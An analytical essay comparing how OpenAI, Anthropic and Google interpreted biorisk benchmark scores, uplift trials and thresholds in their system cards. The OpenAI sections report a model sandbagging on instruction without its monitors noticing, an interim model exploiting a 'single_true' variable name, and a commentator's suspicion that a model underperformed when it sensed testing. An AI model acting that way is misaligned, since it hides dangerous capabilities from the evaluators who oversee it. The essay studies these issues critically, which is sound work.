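Now that OpenAI has conceded High, the remaining question is whether each new model has reached Critical. Testing how much a model helps novices provides little evidence of that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, describes several tests intended to help assess whether a model has reached Critical, each with an indicative threshold.

One of the newer tests uses data from an academic experiment on viruses that infect bacteria. The model has to predict how the viruses evolve. Its score is a negative log-likelihood, which measures how little probability it assigned to what actually happened, so lower is better. OpenAI set the threshold at 9.40, based on a statistical baseline built from mutations that recur in the data, internal discussion, and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra missed the threshold by a wide margin, scoring 13.13,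 as did a "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse, which scored 12.58.

This low score is much better documented than the one on Cloning Scenarios in 2024. The threshold is public, OpenAI explains its source, and results from the non-refusing version show that refusals were not the main reason for the low score. But an expert might not need this ability from a model. OpenAI says that the experiment is not "directly threat relevant", though it believes that more advanced forms of the skill could be relevant to pathogen design. The low score is evidence against one route to Critical but weaker evidence against the others, because a model that is poor at predicting viral evolution might still help an expert with planning, literature or software. In an assessment of earlier OpenAI models, SecureBio concluded that their potential to help expert actors with sophisticated planning "remains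 a critical biosecurity consideration".

OpenAI retired two other tests after reporting Astra's scores on them.

| Retired test | Indicative threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which protein will bind to a target | 30% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Designing DNA that binds to regulatory proteins, compared with a free design program | 90% win rate | 13.7% | 11.27% |

OpenAI dropped these two tests even though Astra scored far below both thresholds and lower than the previous model did. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't drop tests only when they become inconvenient. OpenAI also says it was working on replacements before it began testing Astra.

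One of the flaws it found was in the protein test, where the model chooses among five candidates without being told that exactly one of them binds. Some interim versions of the model inferred this from a variable name in the test environment that included "single_true". With that information, picking a candidate at random would be right about 20% of the time, which is two-thirds of the threshold and requires no biology.

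For the same reason, 0.0% is an odd score. If the test gives credit only for naming the one true binder, a model that guessed a single candidate each time would have scored far higher. Astra probably named several binders, or none, and in that case the score partly reflects how it understood the question. The helpful-only version also scored 0.0%, so refusals are unlikely to explain the score. The result is below the threshold, but it is poor evidence of what Astra knows about proteins.

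The DNA test is flawed because another AI model supplies its "correct" answers. OpenAI expects that as models improve, it will become harder to tell real progress from imitation of that model's mistakes. This objection applies mainly to high scores, but OpenAI raised it while scores were low and stopped relying on the test for reassurance at the same time, so the objection was not an excuse for a high score.

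Another part of the card gives a different reason for caution about Astra's low scores. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, the model could do so without its monitors noticing. This does not show that Astra sandbagged on the biology tests, but OpenAI could not rule it out by relying on those monitors alone. Using a version trained not to refuse does not prevent sandbagging either, because a model can answer every question and still deliberately answer badly.

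OpenAI's research also makes the protein result harder to interpret. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reports that the GPT-6 family can design new proteins using only reasoning and code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets. The announcement also reports that OpenAI's latest models matched or beat specialised programs on most tasks in computational tests, which included ranking how changes to a protein affect its binding.

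The two results can both be true. The retired test used candidates that a specialised program had already rated as likely binders, so the model had to distinguish one that worked from failures that also looked promising. Some of the November results come from an unreleased research model, and specialised programs helped supply sequences and choose candidates for the laboratory. Still, the November results showed within three months that the 0.0% score did not mean these models were hopeless at protein design.

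### SecureBio's scores

OpenAI also has SecureBio test its models before release. Besides the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio uses the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and World-Class Biology, which covers highly specialised knowledge. It also sets agentic tasks. In ReproBAIT, the model must rebuild published biological AI tools from their papers, and in Advanced Screening Evasion it must get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

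| SecureBio test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Below Astra | 57.8% | About 61% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 66.5% | 65.9% | Slightly higher |
| World-Class Biology | 67.6% | 59.2% | Lower |
| ReproBAIT, share of published performance | 69% | 83% | 77.9% to 106.6%, depending on the task |
| Advanced Screening Evasion | 72.6% | 72.8% | 69.8% |

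Astra scored 57.8% on virology, the highest score SecureBio had seen and more than twice the expert baseline. In the agentic evaluations, both versions that SecureBio tested produced usable protein designs within the limits of the task, which no earlier model had done. On the screening test, Astra gave the first answer to earn full marks on both criteria, though SecureBio's reviewers doubted that the answer would be practical.

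The Astra card sets no threshold for any of these scores, whereas OpenAI's own tests for Critical, on which Astra did badly, have one. A critic could see the old pattern here, with low scores counting toward the verdict and high ones reported for information. A respectable reason for the difference is that most of SecureBio's knowledge tests concern established biology, and OpenAI had already accepted that its models were High. But this does not fully justify the difference, because Critical concerns help for experts, and a model that outscores specialists in their own field, or rebuilds research software from a paper, may well be useful to an expert. OpenAI does not say what score on these tests, if any, would make it reconsider its verdict.

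### GPT-Rosalind-6 and the treatment of refusals

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of Astra for approved biology laboratories. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights as Astra, with no additional training. OpenAI changed which requests the model refuses and who can use it. The two models should therefore have the same knowledge, so comparing their scores shows how much refusals alone can lower a test result.

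Refusals can lower a model's score considerably. On a test of biological-risk knowledge made with Gryphon Scientific, Astra refused 29.2% of questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. When OpenAI gave no credit for refusals and graded the most common of 32 answers to each question, Astra scored 63.3% and GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3%. A reader who saw only Astra's 63.3% would have underestimated what it knew by at least 15 points.

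Different ways of correcting for refusals give different scores. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and answers 48 of the other 80 correctly. It scores 48% if refusals count as wrong answers, 60% if they are left out, which is SecureBio's method, and 68% if they count as correct. The last method will usually overstate the model's knowledge, because the model would have gotten some of the refused questions wrong, but in a safety test this errs on the side of caution.

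Infobae reports that OpenAI used this most cautious method for GPT-Rosalind-6. It raised the score from 78.3%, just below the indicative threshold of 80% for High, to 85.0%. With this adjustment, the model passed the High thresholds on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept the High designation despite the result of the fourth. This is the opposite of the conduct the critics describe, although it was easy for OpenAI, which had applied High to its leading models for more than a year.

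If the test with the 80% threshold for High is the Gryphon test from 2024 or a close successor, o1-preview's 69.1% would have fallen below that threshold. This modestly supports the original verdict, though the 2024 score was for an unfinished version and OpenAI may have scored it differently. The 80% figure also came two years too late to help anyone judging the card at the time.

On the same day, OpenAI corrected SecureBio's World-Class Biology result in the Astra card from 61.6% to 59.2%. The original figure came from a run with web search, which the models in the comparison did not have. The correction was needed for a fair comparison and did not change any verdict.

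### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate sections for tests used to assess High, tests used to assess Critical, and "additional informational assessments". This improves on the o3 card, which did not make clear which results had determined the model's classification. OpenAI again judged the new model to be High in biology and chemistry.

The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarises the biology results as a slight decline on the tests for High and a small net gain on those for Critical. Among the outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found gains in some areas and losses in others, and two leading experts thought the model was weak overall at coming up with threats.

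Judging by the section numbers thezvi gives, OpenAI lists Sequitur's and SecureBio's work among the informational assessments. The most alarming of these results therefore came from a test that OpenAI does not classify as a threshold assessment. But SecureBio's milder findings are also listed there, which suggests that OpenAI sorted the tests by type rather than by result. This classification would become hard to defend if outside evaluators kept finding large gains that OpenAI's own tests missed.

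thezvi has a darker explanation for the disagreement. He thinks the model probably sensed that it was being tested and did less well than it could have, whether or not it chose to. He points out that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and sees hints of the same behaviour in its answers to SecureBio. The worry is reasonable, given what OpenAI found when it asked the earlier Astra to sandbag. But tests of different skills often disagree without anyone hiding anything, as ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench did in 2024. Further training aimed at the tasks would help to separate the two explanations, since a model that had been holding back should improve quickly. Even thezvi doubts that the model deserves the Critical designation, though he is not confident that it doesn't.

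SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, found no "distinct step change" in biological ability. The model scored far above the median expert on SecureBio's knowledge tests, but so had its predecessors. The report's most important finding was that an early version, tested with the separate filters for biological content switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests in the screening test. Earlier models had refused all of them in the same conditions. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November, including one that refused every request with the filters off. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

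An outside result about refusals thus led OpenAI to change a model within about a week. Now that OpenAI accepts the High designation, much of the case for releasing its models depends on their refusing harmful requests. The results are not always so good. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best performers refused over 90%.

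OpenAI has partly met the demand for a falsification condition for Critical. It has published scores on its own tests that would be signs of danger, which it had not done for o1-preview or o3. But these thresholds are only indicative, and crossing one may lead only to further study. OpenAI says in the GPT-6.2 card, as quoted by thezvi, that it is "beginning to prepare" for crossing Critical in biology and is developing four representative scenarios to guide its analysis and safeguards. If it said which results would make each scenario plausible, outsiders could check its next verdict against more definite criteria.

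## Anthropic's LAB-Bench results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4

Anthropic's 2025 system cards are easier to check than OpenAI's because Anthropic printed a threshold beside most of its biology tests. Ho and Berg found no clear thresholds for individual tests in the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic's thresholds also make its inconsistencies easier to spot. The most direct example of the alleged asymmetry is its treatment of LAB-Bench, FutureHouse's test of ordinary biological research.

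In February 2025 Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that it considered LAB-Bench "saturated for the purposes of ASL determination" and no longer a valid rule-out evaluation. (The ASL determination is the decision whether a model needs the stricter ASL-3 safeguards or only the ordinary ASL-2 ones.) In May Anthropic published a joint card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, with LAB-Bench results for both. Stein-Perlman complained that Anthropic neither repeated nor acknowledged its earlier statement, and simply said that the new models were below the threshold.

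### The same test in two cards

Anthropic used the same four parts of LAB-Bench each time: ProtocolQA, Cloning Scenarios, SeqQA (manipulating DNA and protein sequences), and FigQA (reading scientific figures). It also kept the same threshold, which was performing at or above human level on all four.

| Model | Result | Comment on saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Slightly above its predecessor on all four parts | Saturated, no longer a valid rule-out |
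| Claude Opus 4 | At or above human level on three parts, substantially below on FigQA | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three parts, "nearing the human baseline" | None |

Stein-Perlman is right about the omission. Anthropic does not explicitly say in the LAB-Bench entry that the models were below the threshold, at least in the version of the card it revised that September, but the results show that they were. Opus 4 fell short only because of FigQA.

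That is a weak reason for reassurance. Because the threshold requires human-level performance on all four parts, the model's weakest part determines the result, which makes sense only if a dangerous model would need all four skills. It's hard to see why a model that understands protocols and cloning as well as a specialist would be harmless because it misreads graphs, when its user can read them. Anthropic also ran the test without search or bioinformatics tools, although it says in the same card that it gives models search tools for knowledge tests. A score just under the threshold therefore shows little, and Anthropic's decision in February to stop treating the test as a rule-out was sound.

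Anthropic also declared the test saturated earlier than its own threshold required. Sonnet 4 beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three of the four parts and was still only nearing human level, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet had probably not reached the threshold at the time. Anthropic could have kept reporting that its model scored below the threshold. It gave up that reassuring result instead, which is close to the opposite of what the critics describe. In May, however, Anthropic reported the result again without the warning.

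Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, an addendum for the next version of Opus, lists Opus 4's scores as 0.68 on ProtocolQA, 0.69 on SeqQA, 0.55 on Cloning Scenarios and 0.48 on FigQA. In the figures Righetti used to judge o1-preview, human experts scored about 79% on ProtocolQA and 60% on Cloning Scenarios. Opus 4 was below the experts on both, yet Anthropic had written in May that it reached or exceeded the human baseline. Anthropic may have used a different human figure, or the two cards may report different runs, though the second is less likely because the other Opus 4 scores that appear in both cards differ by no more than two percentage points. Readers can't tell from these numbers how saturated the test was.

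Anthropic probably did not rely much on LAB-Bench to clear Sonnet 4. When it summarises why the model stayed below the ASL-3 threshold, it cites virology tasks, biology knowledge, expert red-teaming and an uplift trial, but does not mention LAB-Bench by name. The card still lists the test among its ASL-3 evaluations, with the old threshold, so a reader who had not seen the February card would assume that it still counted. This is a fault in the reporting, but it would take more evidence to show that it affected the verdict.

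Anthropic still labelled other saturated tests in the May card. It called the Virology Capabilities Test saturated, and it wrote that a programming test used to assess AI research ability was "no longer valid as a rule-out evaluation", almost the words it had used about LAB-Bench. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in September 2025, includes a notice that the virology test can no longer rule anything out, but it still gives LAB-Bench's four-part threshold without such a notice. An uncorrected oversight seems a likelier explanation than a plan, since LAB-Bench contributed so little to Anthropic's conclusions.

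### Two models, two verdicts

Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It released Sonnet 4 the same day under ASL-2, saying the model "remained below the thresholds of concern". It based both judgments on the following tests.

| Test | Stated threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial: planning on paper how to acquire a biological weapon | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant additional risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
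| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | 41.1% | Above the expert average, below Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Questions on biological weapons | As good as experts, or better, on more than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | A workable design that evades several screening methods, for at least one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached |
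| LAB-Bench, four parts | Human level on all four | Three of four | Nearing human level |
| Expert red-teaming | No number; experts judge whether release without ASL-3 safeguards would add meaningful risk | Substantially more risk in parts of the process | Some improvement, not enough to increase harm |

The 41.1% for Opus 4 comes from the Sonnet 4.5 card. The screening results in the original card contained an error, which Anthropic corrected with Opus 4.1. No model completed the task in either version.

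The two virology tasks separate the models best. Opus 4 passed the upper threshold on one and came within eight points of it on the other. Two of the remaining tests don't separate the models at all. On the weapons questions, Anthropic's comparison table lists 17 for both models and 18 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though Anthropic had reported 17 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February.

Stein-Perlman calls the threshold for those questions absurd, and he has a point. If Anthropic compared a typical expert's answers with those of other experts, the typical expert should do better on about half the questions. A score of 17 out of 33 is therefore about what an expert might get, and a model would have to do much better to reach the threshold of 27. But ASL-3 is concerned with models that can help people with basic technical training, and an ordinary expert would help them a great deal. A score of 17 is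 "well below the threshold of concern", as Anthropic says, mainly because the threshold is so high. To its credit, Anthropic adds that human grading makes the test unreliable, so here it attached a caveat to a reassuring score.

Anthropic treated the virology test differently. Both new models scored above the stated threshold, but Anthropic dismissed the result because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already exceeded the human baseline. This is reasonable only if other evidence had shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was safe. Otherwise, Anthropic was using one high score as an excuse to ignore the next. Ho and Berg also think Anthropic was wrong to call the test saturated. The best score at the time was 43.8%, by OpenAI's o3, which left plenty of room to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. But the test could no longer provide reassurance, because every recent model now passed it.

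Anthropic judged both models to be far from the higher ASL-4 threshold, which concerned help for state programmes and novel weapons. It used harder tests for this threshold, and its handling of the results was mixed. On a set of "creative biology" questions, where SecureBio expected human experts to score about 10%, Opus 4 averaged 45% and Sonnet 4 averaged 37%. Anthropic counted these scores as weak evidence of safety because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 41%. A threshold that rises with each new model cannot detect gradual progress. Anthropic acknowledged this, describing a possible "frog-boiling effect", and declined to treat the test as a strong rule-out.

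Both models stayed clearly below the lower threshold on four of six computational biology tasks, but many of their answers on the other two were above it. Anthropic explained that a model could get very high scores on some tasks by finding published answers instead of doing the analysis. This is a fair reason to discount a high score, but Anthropic did not say how much of the result on each task came from published answers.

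### The threshold that required 125%

Anthropic relied on the uplift trial in both verdicts. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Every plan contained critical failures.

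Anthropic divides a group's average score by the control group's to get what it calls total uplift. It says an uplift of 5 would create "significant additional risk". Ho and Berg noticed that, with a control score of 25%, an uplift of 5 would require an average of 125%. This threshold could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic does not give the scale's maximum. If the maximum is 100%, no model could have achieved an uplift greater than 4, even if every participant using it had written a perfect plan.

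Anthropic gives an alternative form of the threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, without defining it. The obvious definition is the difference between the two scores, but that would require 105%. Ho and Berg suggest another formula:

raw uplift = (score with the model − control score) ÷ score with the model

An uplift of 5 then gives exactly 0.8, which makes their guess convincing. It also means the alternative is the same threshold written differently, and is just as impossible to reach from a control score of 25%.

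| | Average score | Total uplift | Raw uplift by this formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 | 0.60 |
| Limit of acceptable risk | 70% | 2.8 | 0.64 |
| Significant additional risk | 125% | 5 | 0.80 |

In the February card, Anthropic wrote that its threat analysis had produced the limits of 2.8 and 5 for a "real-world" uplift trial, and that it applied similar limits to the trial on paper to be conservative. A multiplier is a suitable measure for rare outcomes. If 2% of unaided attempts succeeded, for instance, a fivefold increase would bring the figure to 10%. But multipliers are poorly suited to a marking scheme, because people who would certainly fail in practice still get marks for the parts they get right. The control group's 25% is made up of such marks, which limits how large the uplift can appear.

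Anthropic was right that planning on paper is easier than carrying out a plan, so using the same limits is cautious in that respect. But the ceiling has the opposite effect, and nobody outside Anthropic can say which effect is larger.

In February there was also a simpler criterion. Before running the trial, Anthropic had registered an average score of 80% with the model as a sign of ASL-3 capability, and said that an average below 50% would suggest several key steps were wrong. The 80% threshold was attainable. Anthropic did not mention this criterion in the May card. Under it, Opus 4 would have scored between the two thresholds and Sonnet 4 below 50%.

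The old and new scores are not quite comparable because Deloitte had revised its marking scheme. Anthropic had reported an uplift of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, but the figure under the revised scheme was 1.53. The limits stayed at 2.8 and 5. If the revision reduced every model's uplift by the same proportion, Opus 4's 2.53 would have been about 3.5 under the old scheme, above the acceptable limit of 2.8, and Sonnet 4's 1.70 would have been about 2.3, below it. This conversion is rough, since the revision may have affected strong and weak plans differently, but it suggests that the revision made the 2.8 limit harder to exceed.

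The upper threshold was therefore useless as a test of danger, at least on a scale that ends at 100%. Anthropic didn't wait for an uplift of 5 before applying stricter safeguards. If it had, the trial could never have triggered them, and the charge of asymmetry would have been proved for this test.

### Why Opus 4 got the safeguards

Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was below 2.8, the level up to which Anthropic had said the risk would be acceptable. Anthropic still judged the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3, although a developer looking for reasons to avoid safeguards could have cited the score as being within the limit. The small size of the trial justified Anthropic's caution. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, with the same 63% for the Opus 4 group, the uplift would have been above the limit. A difference of three points is small for groups of at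 most ten people.

Other evidence pointed the same way. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 performed clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some tests, and that some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Perrigo's TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that Opus 4 had outperformed earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told the magazine that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

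In February, Anthropic noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was starting to match or exceed human performance on several automated tests, but that some routes to a biological weapon require specialised skill or tacit knowledge that standard benchmarks do not cover. This reason for not taking high scores at face value applied equally to Opus 4 three months later. Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 even though it still believed that tacit knowledge mattered and was unsure how much.

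After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had already decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready early and to learn from running them. The test results for Opus 4 were therefore only part of the reason for the decision. Earlier results also contributed, since Anthropic based the plan partly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. In the February card, it had also warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3.

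Advance preparation made it easier for Anthropic to act on a high score, as it may have for OpenAI with ChatGPT agent two months later. Acting still had drawbacks, because the classifiers that screen conversations for help with biological weapons use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests. Anthropic also reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if further study showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

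Ho and Berg thought the decision largely justified, though they found the process rather opaque. They reasoned only that the tests had not ruled out the danger, which is enough for a precautionary designation. Opus 4 is therefore good evidence against the claim that developers always explain away high scores. Anthropic even acted on an uplift trial score that it could have ignored under its published threshold.

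### Why Sonnet 4 did not

The case for Sonnet 4 is weaker because of how Anthropic defines its evaluations. Anthropic distinguishes rule-out evaluations from rule-in evaluations, in which success shows that a model has crossed a threshold. It says it aimed to rule out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, so Sonnet 4 had to fail the rule-out tests.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks. Both scores were above 50%, the threshold below which Anthropic would have ruled ASL-3 out, and fell in the middle range where Anthropic says "additional evaluation" is required. Anthropic commented that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-*in* threshold. That is true, but it does not show that ASL-3 can be ruled out, because a model can score between the two thresholds. In February, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% on an earlier form of the evaluation, Anthropic had said plainly that the result could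 neither rule ASL-3 out nor rule it in.

Sonnet 4 also exceeded the threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test. Both models missed the threshold on the weapons questions with the same score, and neither could complete the screening task, so these results can't explain the different verdicts. The remaining evidence, from the red-teaming and the uplift trial, does favour Sonnet 4. Its uplift of 1.70 is well below 2.8. However, Anthropic admits that the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was "likely less capable" than the released version. Anthropic planned more testing and did not expect the results to change its verdict.

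Much of the remaining argument is that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. Stein-Perlman objects that this doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 was over the threshold, so it did not know how much weaker than Opus 4 a model had to be to fall under it. If Opus 4 was well over the threshold, a weaker model could be over it too.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a better comparison because Anthropic had already cleared it. Deloitte's red-teamers found that Sonnet 4 performed much like that model. Under the revised marking scheme, Sonnet 4's uplift was 1.70, against 1.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it did slightly worse on the Virology Capabilities Test. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet was safe under ASL-2, Sonnet 4 probably was too. This argument depends on the earlier clearance being sound, though, and Anthropic had described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as "sufficiently far away"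 from the threshold while expecting that its next model might cross it. Clearing each model by comparison with the last also risks missing gradual progress, a risk Anthropic had acknowledged with the creative biology questions.

The verdict on Sonnet 4 was plausible, but the published tests did not rule out ASL-3 in the sense Anthropic had defined. Anthropic could have said that several of its rule-out tests no longer worked and that it was relying on the uplift trial, the red-teamers and the similarity to an earlier model. Readers could then have judged whether that evidence was enough. The card instead lists thresholds, some already passed or too high to matter, and does not make clear which ones decided the outcome.

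Anthropic again used Opus 4 as the comparison when it released Sonnet 4.5 in September. Sonnet 4.5 scored 89% and 88% on the two virology tasks, higher than Opus 4, and about the same on most other tests. Anthropic decided from this similarity alone that Sonnet 4.5 needed ASL-3 safeguards, a less convenient result for the company, without running a new uplift trial or bringing in outside red-teamers. It had exempted the previous Sonnet model from those safeguards because that model was weaker than Opus 4. The two decisions are consistent, but they don't show where the actual threshold is.

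### Anthropic's later explanation

Anthropic's later publications do not explain why the LAB-Bench warning disappeared or how an uplift of 5 was possible. On launch day, a spokesperson responded to the journalist Garrison Lovely's criticism about a different promise, to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) reports that the company called the 2023 policy containing that promise "outdated".

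Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) gives a fuller defence of the decision on Opus 4. Anthropic calls paper-based uplift trials imperfect proxies but says they show that a model could plausibly give a non-expert better help than the internet does. It writes that participants with either Claude 4 model, and especially with Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer critical errors. This description of Sonnet 4's result is less reassuring than the system card's, which stressed how far the model fell short of Opus 4.

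The same post also weakens the argument from tacit knowledge. Anthropic describes a small laboratory trial from 2024 in which eight people carried out basic, harmless biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no detectable difference, but all the participants did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think. The trial was too small and its tasks too simple to settle the matter, but it took place before the February card, in which Anthropic named tacit knowledge as a reason why high benchmark scores might not translate into real-world ability. Anthropic acknowledged there that some experts thought the barrier overstated, but did not mention that its own pilot had suggested the same.

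## Google's Gemini reports and the missing statement of what would change the verdict

Google's biology results are harder to check than Anthropic's because Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores without thresholds or human results for comparison. It launched the model in late March 2025 without a safety report. Critics cited by Fortune (2025) said this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google DeepMind's technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, followed that summer with results on six multiple-choice tests: an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, three parts of LAB-Bench, and the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored every earlier Gemini model on all six.

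Google said these questions cover information that is "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing severe harm, so a model that cannot answer them is less likely to be dangerous. Rule-out evaluations rely on this reasoning, but Google did not say what score would count as failing.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added the missing human scores to Google's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model, because it had to choose one answer from a list while the experts had to find every correct one. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the single-answer version, but 35% and 44% on the harder one. Allowing for this difference, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not clearly fail any of the six tests, so by Google's own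 reasoning the results gave little reassurance.

### A verdict that no score could change

Google still concluded that the model was below its biology threshold. At the time, the threshold covered models that could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and so substantially increase that person's ability to cause mass casualties. According to the AI Agent Index, an online catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT, Google's reason was that no current Gemini model "consistently or completely enables progress through key bottleneck stages". Bottleneck stages are the complex steps an attacker must get right for the attack to succeed.

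Google based this judgement on open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Experts read the model's answers and found many detailed and accurate, and some potentially actionable. Google did not say how many questions it asked, how many experts read the answers, or how many of the bottleneck steps the model could handle. Outside experts also posed as attackers and tried to plan a chemical or biological attack with an earlier version of the model. They found its steps too general to enable a malicious actor.

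Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as experts or better on the six multiple-choice tests, and Google concluded that the model was below the threshold. Google would have concluded the same if the model had done no better than guessing on all six. If no score could have raised Google's estimate of the danger, then by Bayes' rule no score could have lowered it either, so Google could have left the chart out of the report without weakening its argument.

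Google may have used the scores as a screen without saying so, ending the inquiry if a score was low and sending the model to the experts if it was high. That would be sensible, but Google had already put the same open-ended questions to earlier models, and it did not say what score would send a model to the experts. The charge of asymmetry does not quite fit this case, because the report does not show Google relying on the tests when scores were low, and the scores seem to have had no effect on the verdict either way.

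The phrase "consistently or completely" is also a stricter standard than the threshold. A model that reliably guided a novice through four of five bottleneck steps would not enable the attack completely, but it might well assist the novice significantly. One missing step is enough to stop an attack if the attacker has no other way past it, but readers cannot judge how safe the gap is without at least a rough idea of how many steps remain.

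Google disclosed more about hacking in the same report. It wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 6 of 12 hard cyber challenges and had passed an alert threshold, a warning level set below the capability threshold. In response, Google began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards. However, it did not say how many solved challenges would set off the alert.

### The biology alert for Deep Think

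Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, reported Google's first biology alert. Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that tests several hypotheses in parallel. Google added an exercise in which eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios as someone with few resources would. It then asked them how much the model would improve a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but they judged that the model provided substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process.

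Google named this exercise and the model's general capabilities as the main reasons for the alert. Deep Think had also scored higher than earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice test, but Google did not list those scores among them. The scores may have contributed to the alert indirectly, since Google chose the scenarios based partly on "early signal from recurrent evaluations".

Google said it could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the threshold, and released it with measures to block dangerous answers, monitor use and disable abusive accounts. This was a precautionary designation, like the one OpenAI made for ChatGPT agent in July. Google could have justified not making it, because it wrote in the same card that Deep Think did not "consistently or completely" enable progress through all the key bottleneck steps, which is almost exactly what it had said when it cleared Gemini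 2.5 Pro.

That standard therefore did not decide the result for Deep Think. Most likely, the added expert exercise gave Google better evidence, and Google rightly gave it more weight. But it is unclear whether Gemini 2.5 Pro would have set off the alert if Google had tested it with the same exercise.

### Gemini 3 Pro and a new threshold

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) says that further analysis "confirmed" that Deep Think was below the threshold, but does not describe the analysis. It also says that the newer Gemini 3 Pro had not reached even the alert threshold for biology. Gemini 3 Pro's LAB-Bench scores had risen significantly, with a notable gain over Deep Think on Cloning Scenarios, but its virology score had not changed significantly.

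Two things had changed since August. Google had revised its framework in September to focus more on the additional harm a model might cause in the real world and less on its abilities in isolation. It described the new version as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The expert evidence was also more reassuring. Red-teamers found that Gemini 3 Pro offered minimal uplift over the web, mostly by saving time, and outside testers found that it sometimes hindered people with less technical training. Google also considered preliminary results from a laboratory trial with novices, which had included Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not disclose them.

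Either change could justify the new verdict. But Google did not say whether Deep Think would have set off the new alert, or whether Gemini 3 Pro would have set off the old one, so readers cannot tell how much the verdict reflects a less dangerous model and how much a more lenient standard. The new threshold is not obviously more lenient, since it covers attackers with medium as well as low resources. Google kept its biology safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro, so the milder verdict gave it little immediate relief.

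Google also stated more plainly how it reads multiple-choice tests. It wrote that lower scores are an indirect signal that a model is less likely to be able to help an attacker. It gave no corresponding meaning to higher scores, saying only that the knowledge tested is not sufficient for harm. Its list of the results behind its biology verdict included the red-teaming, the open-ended questions, the uplift trial and the external testing, but not the multiple-choice tests.

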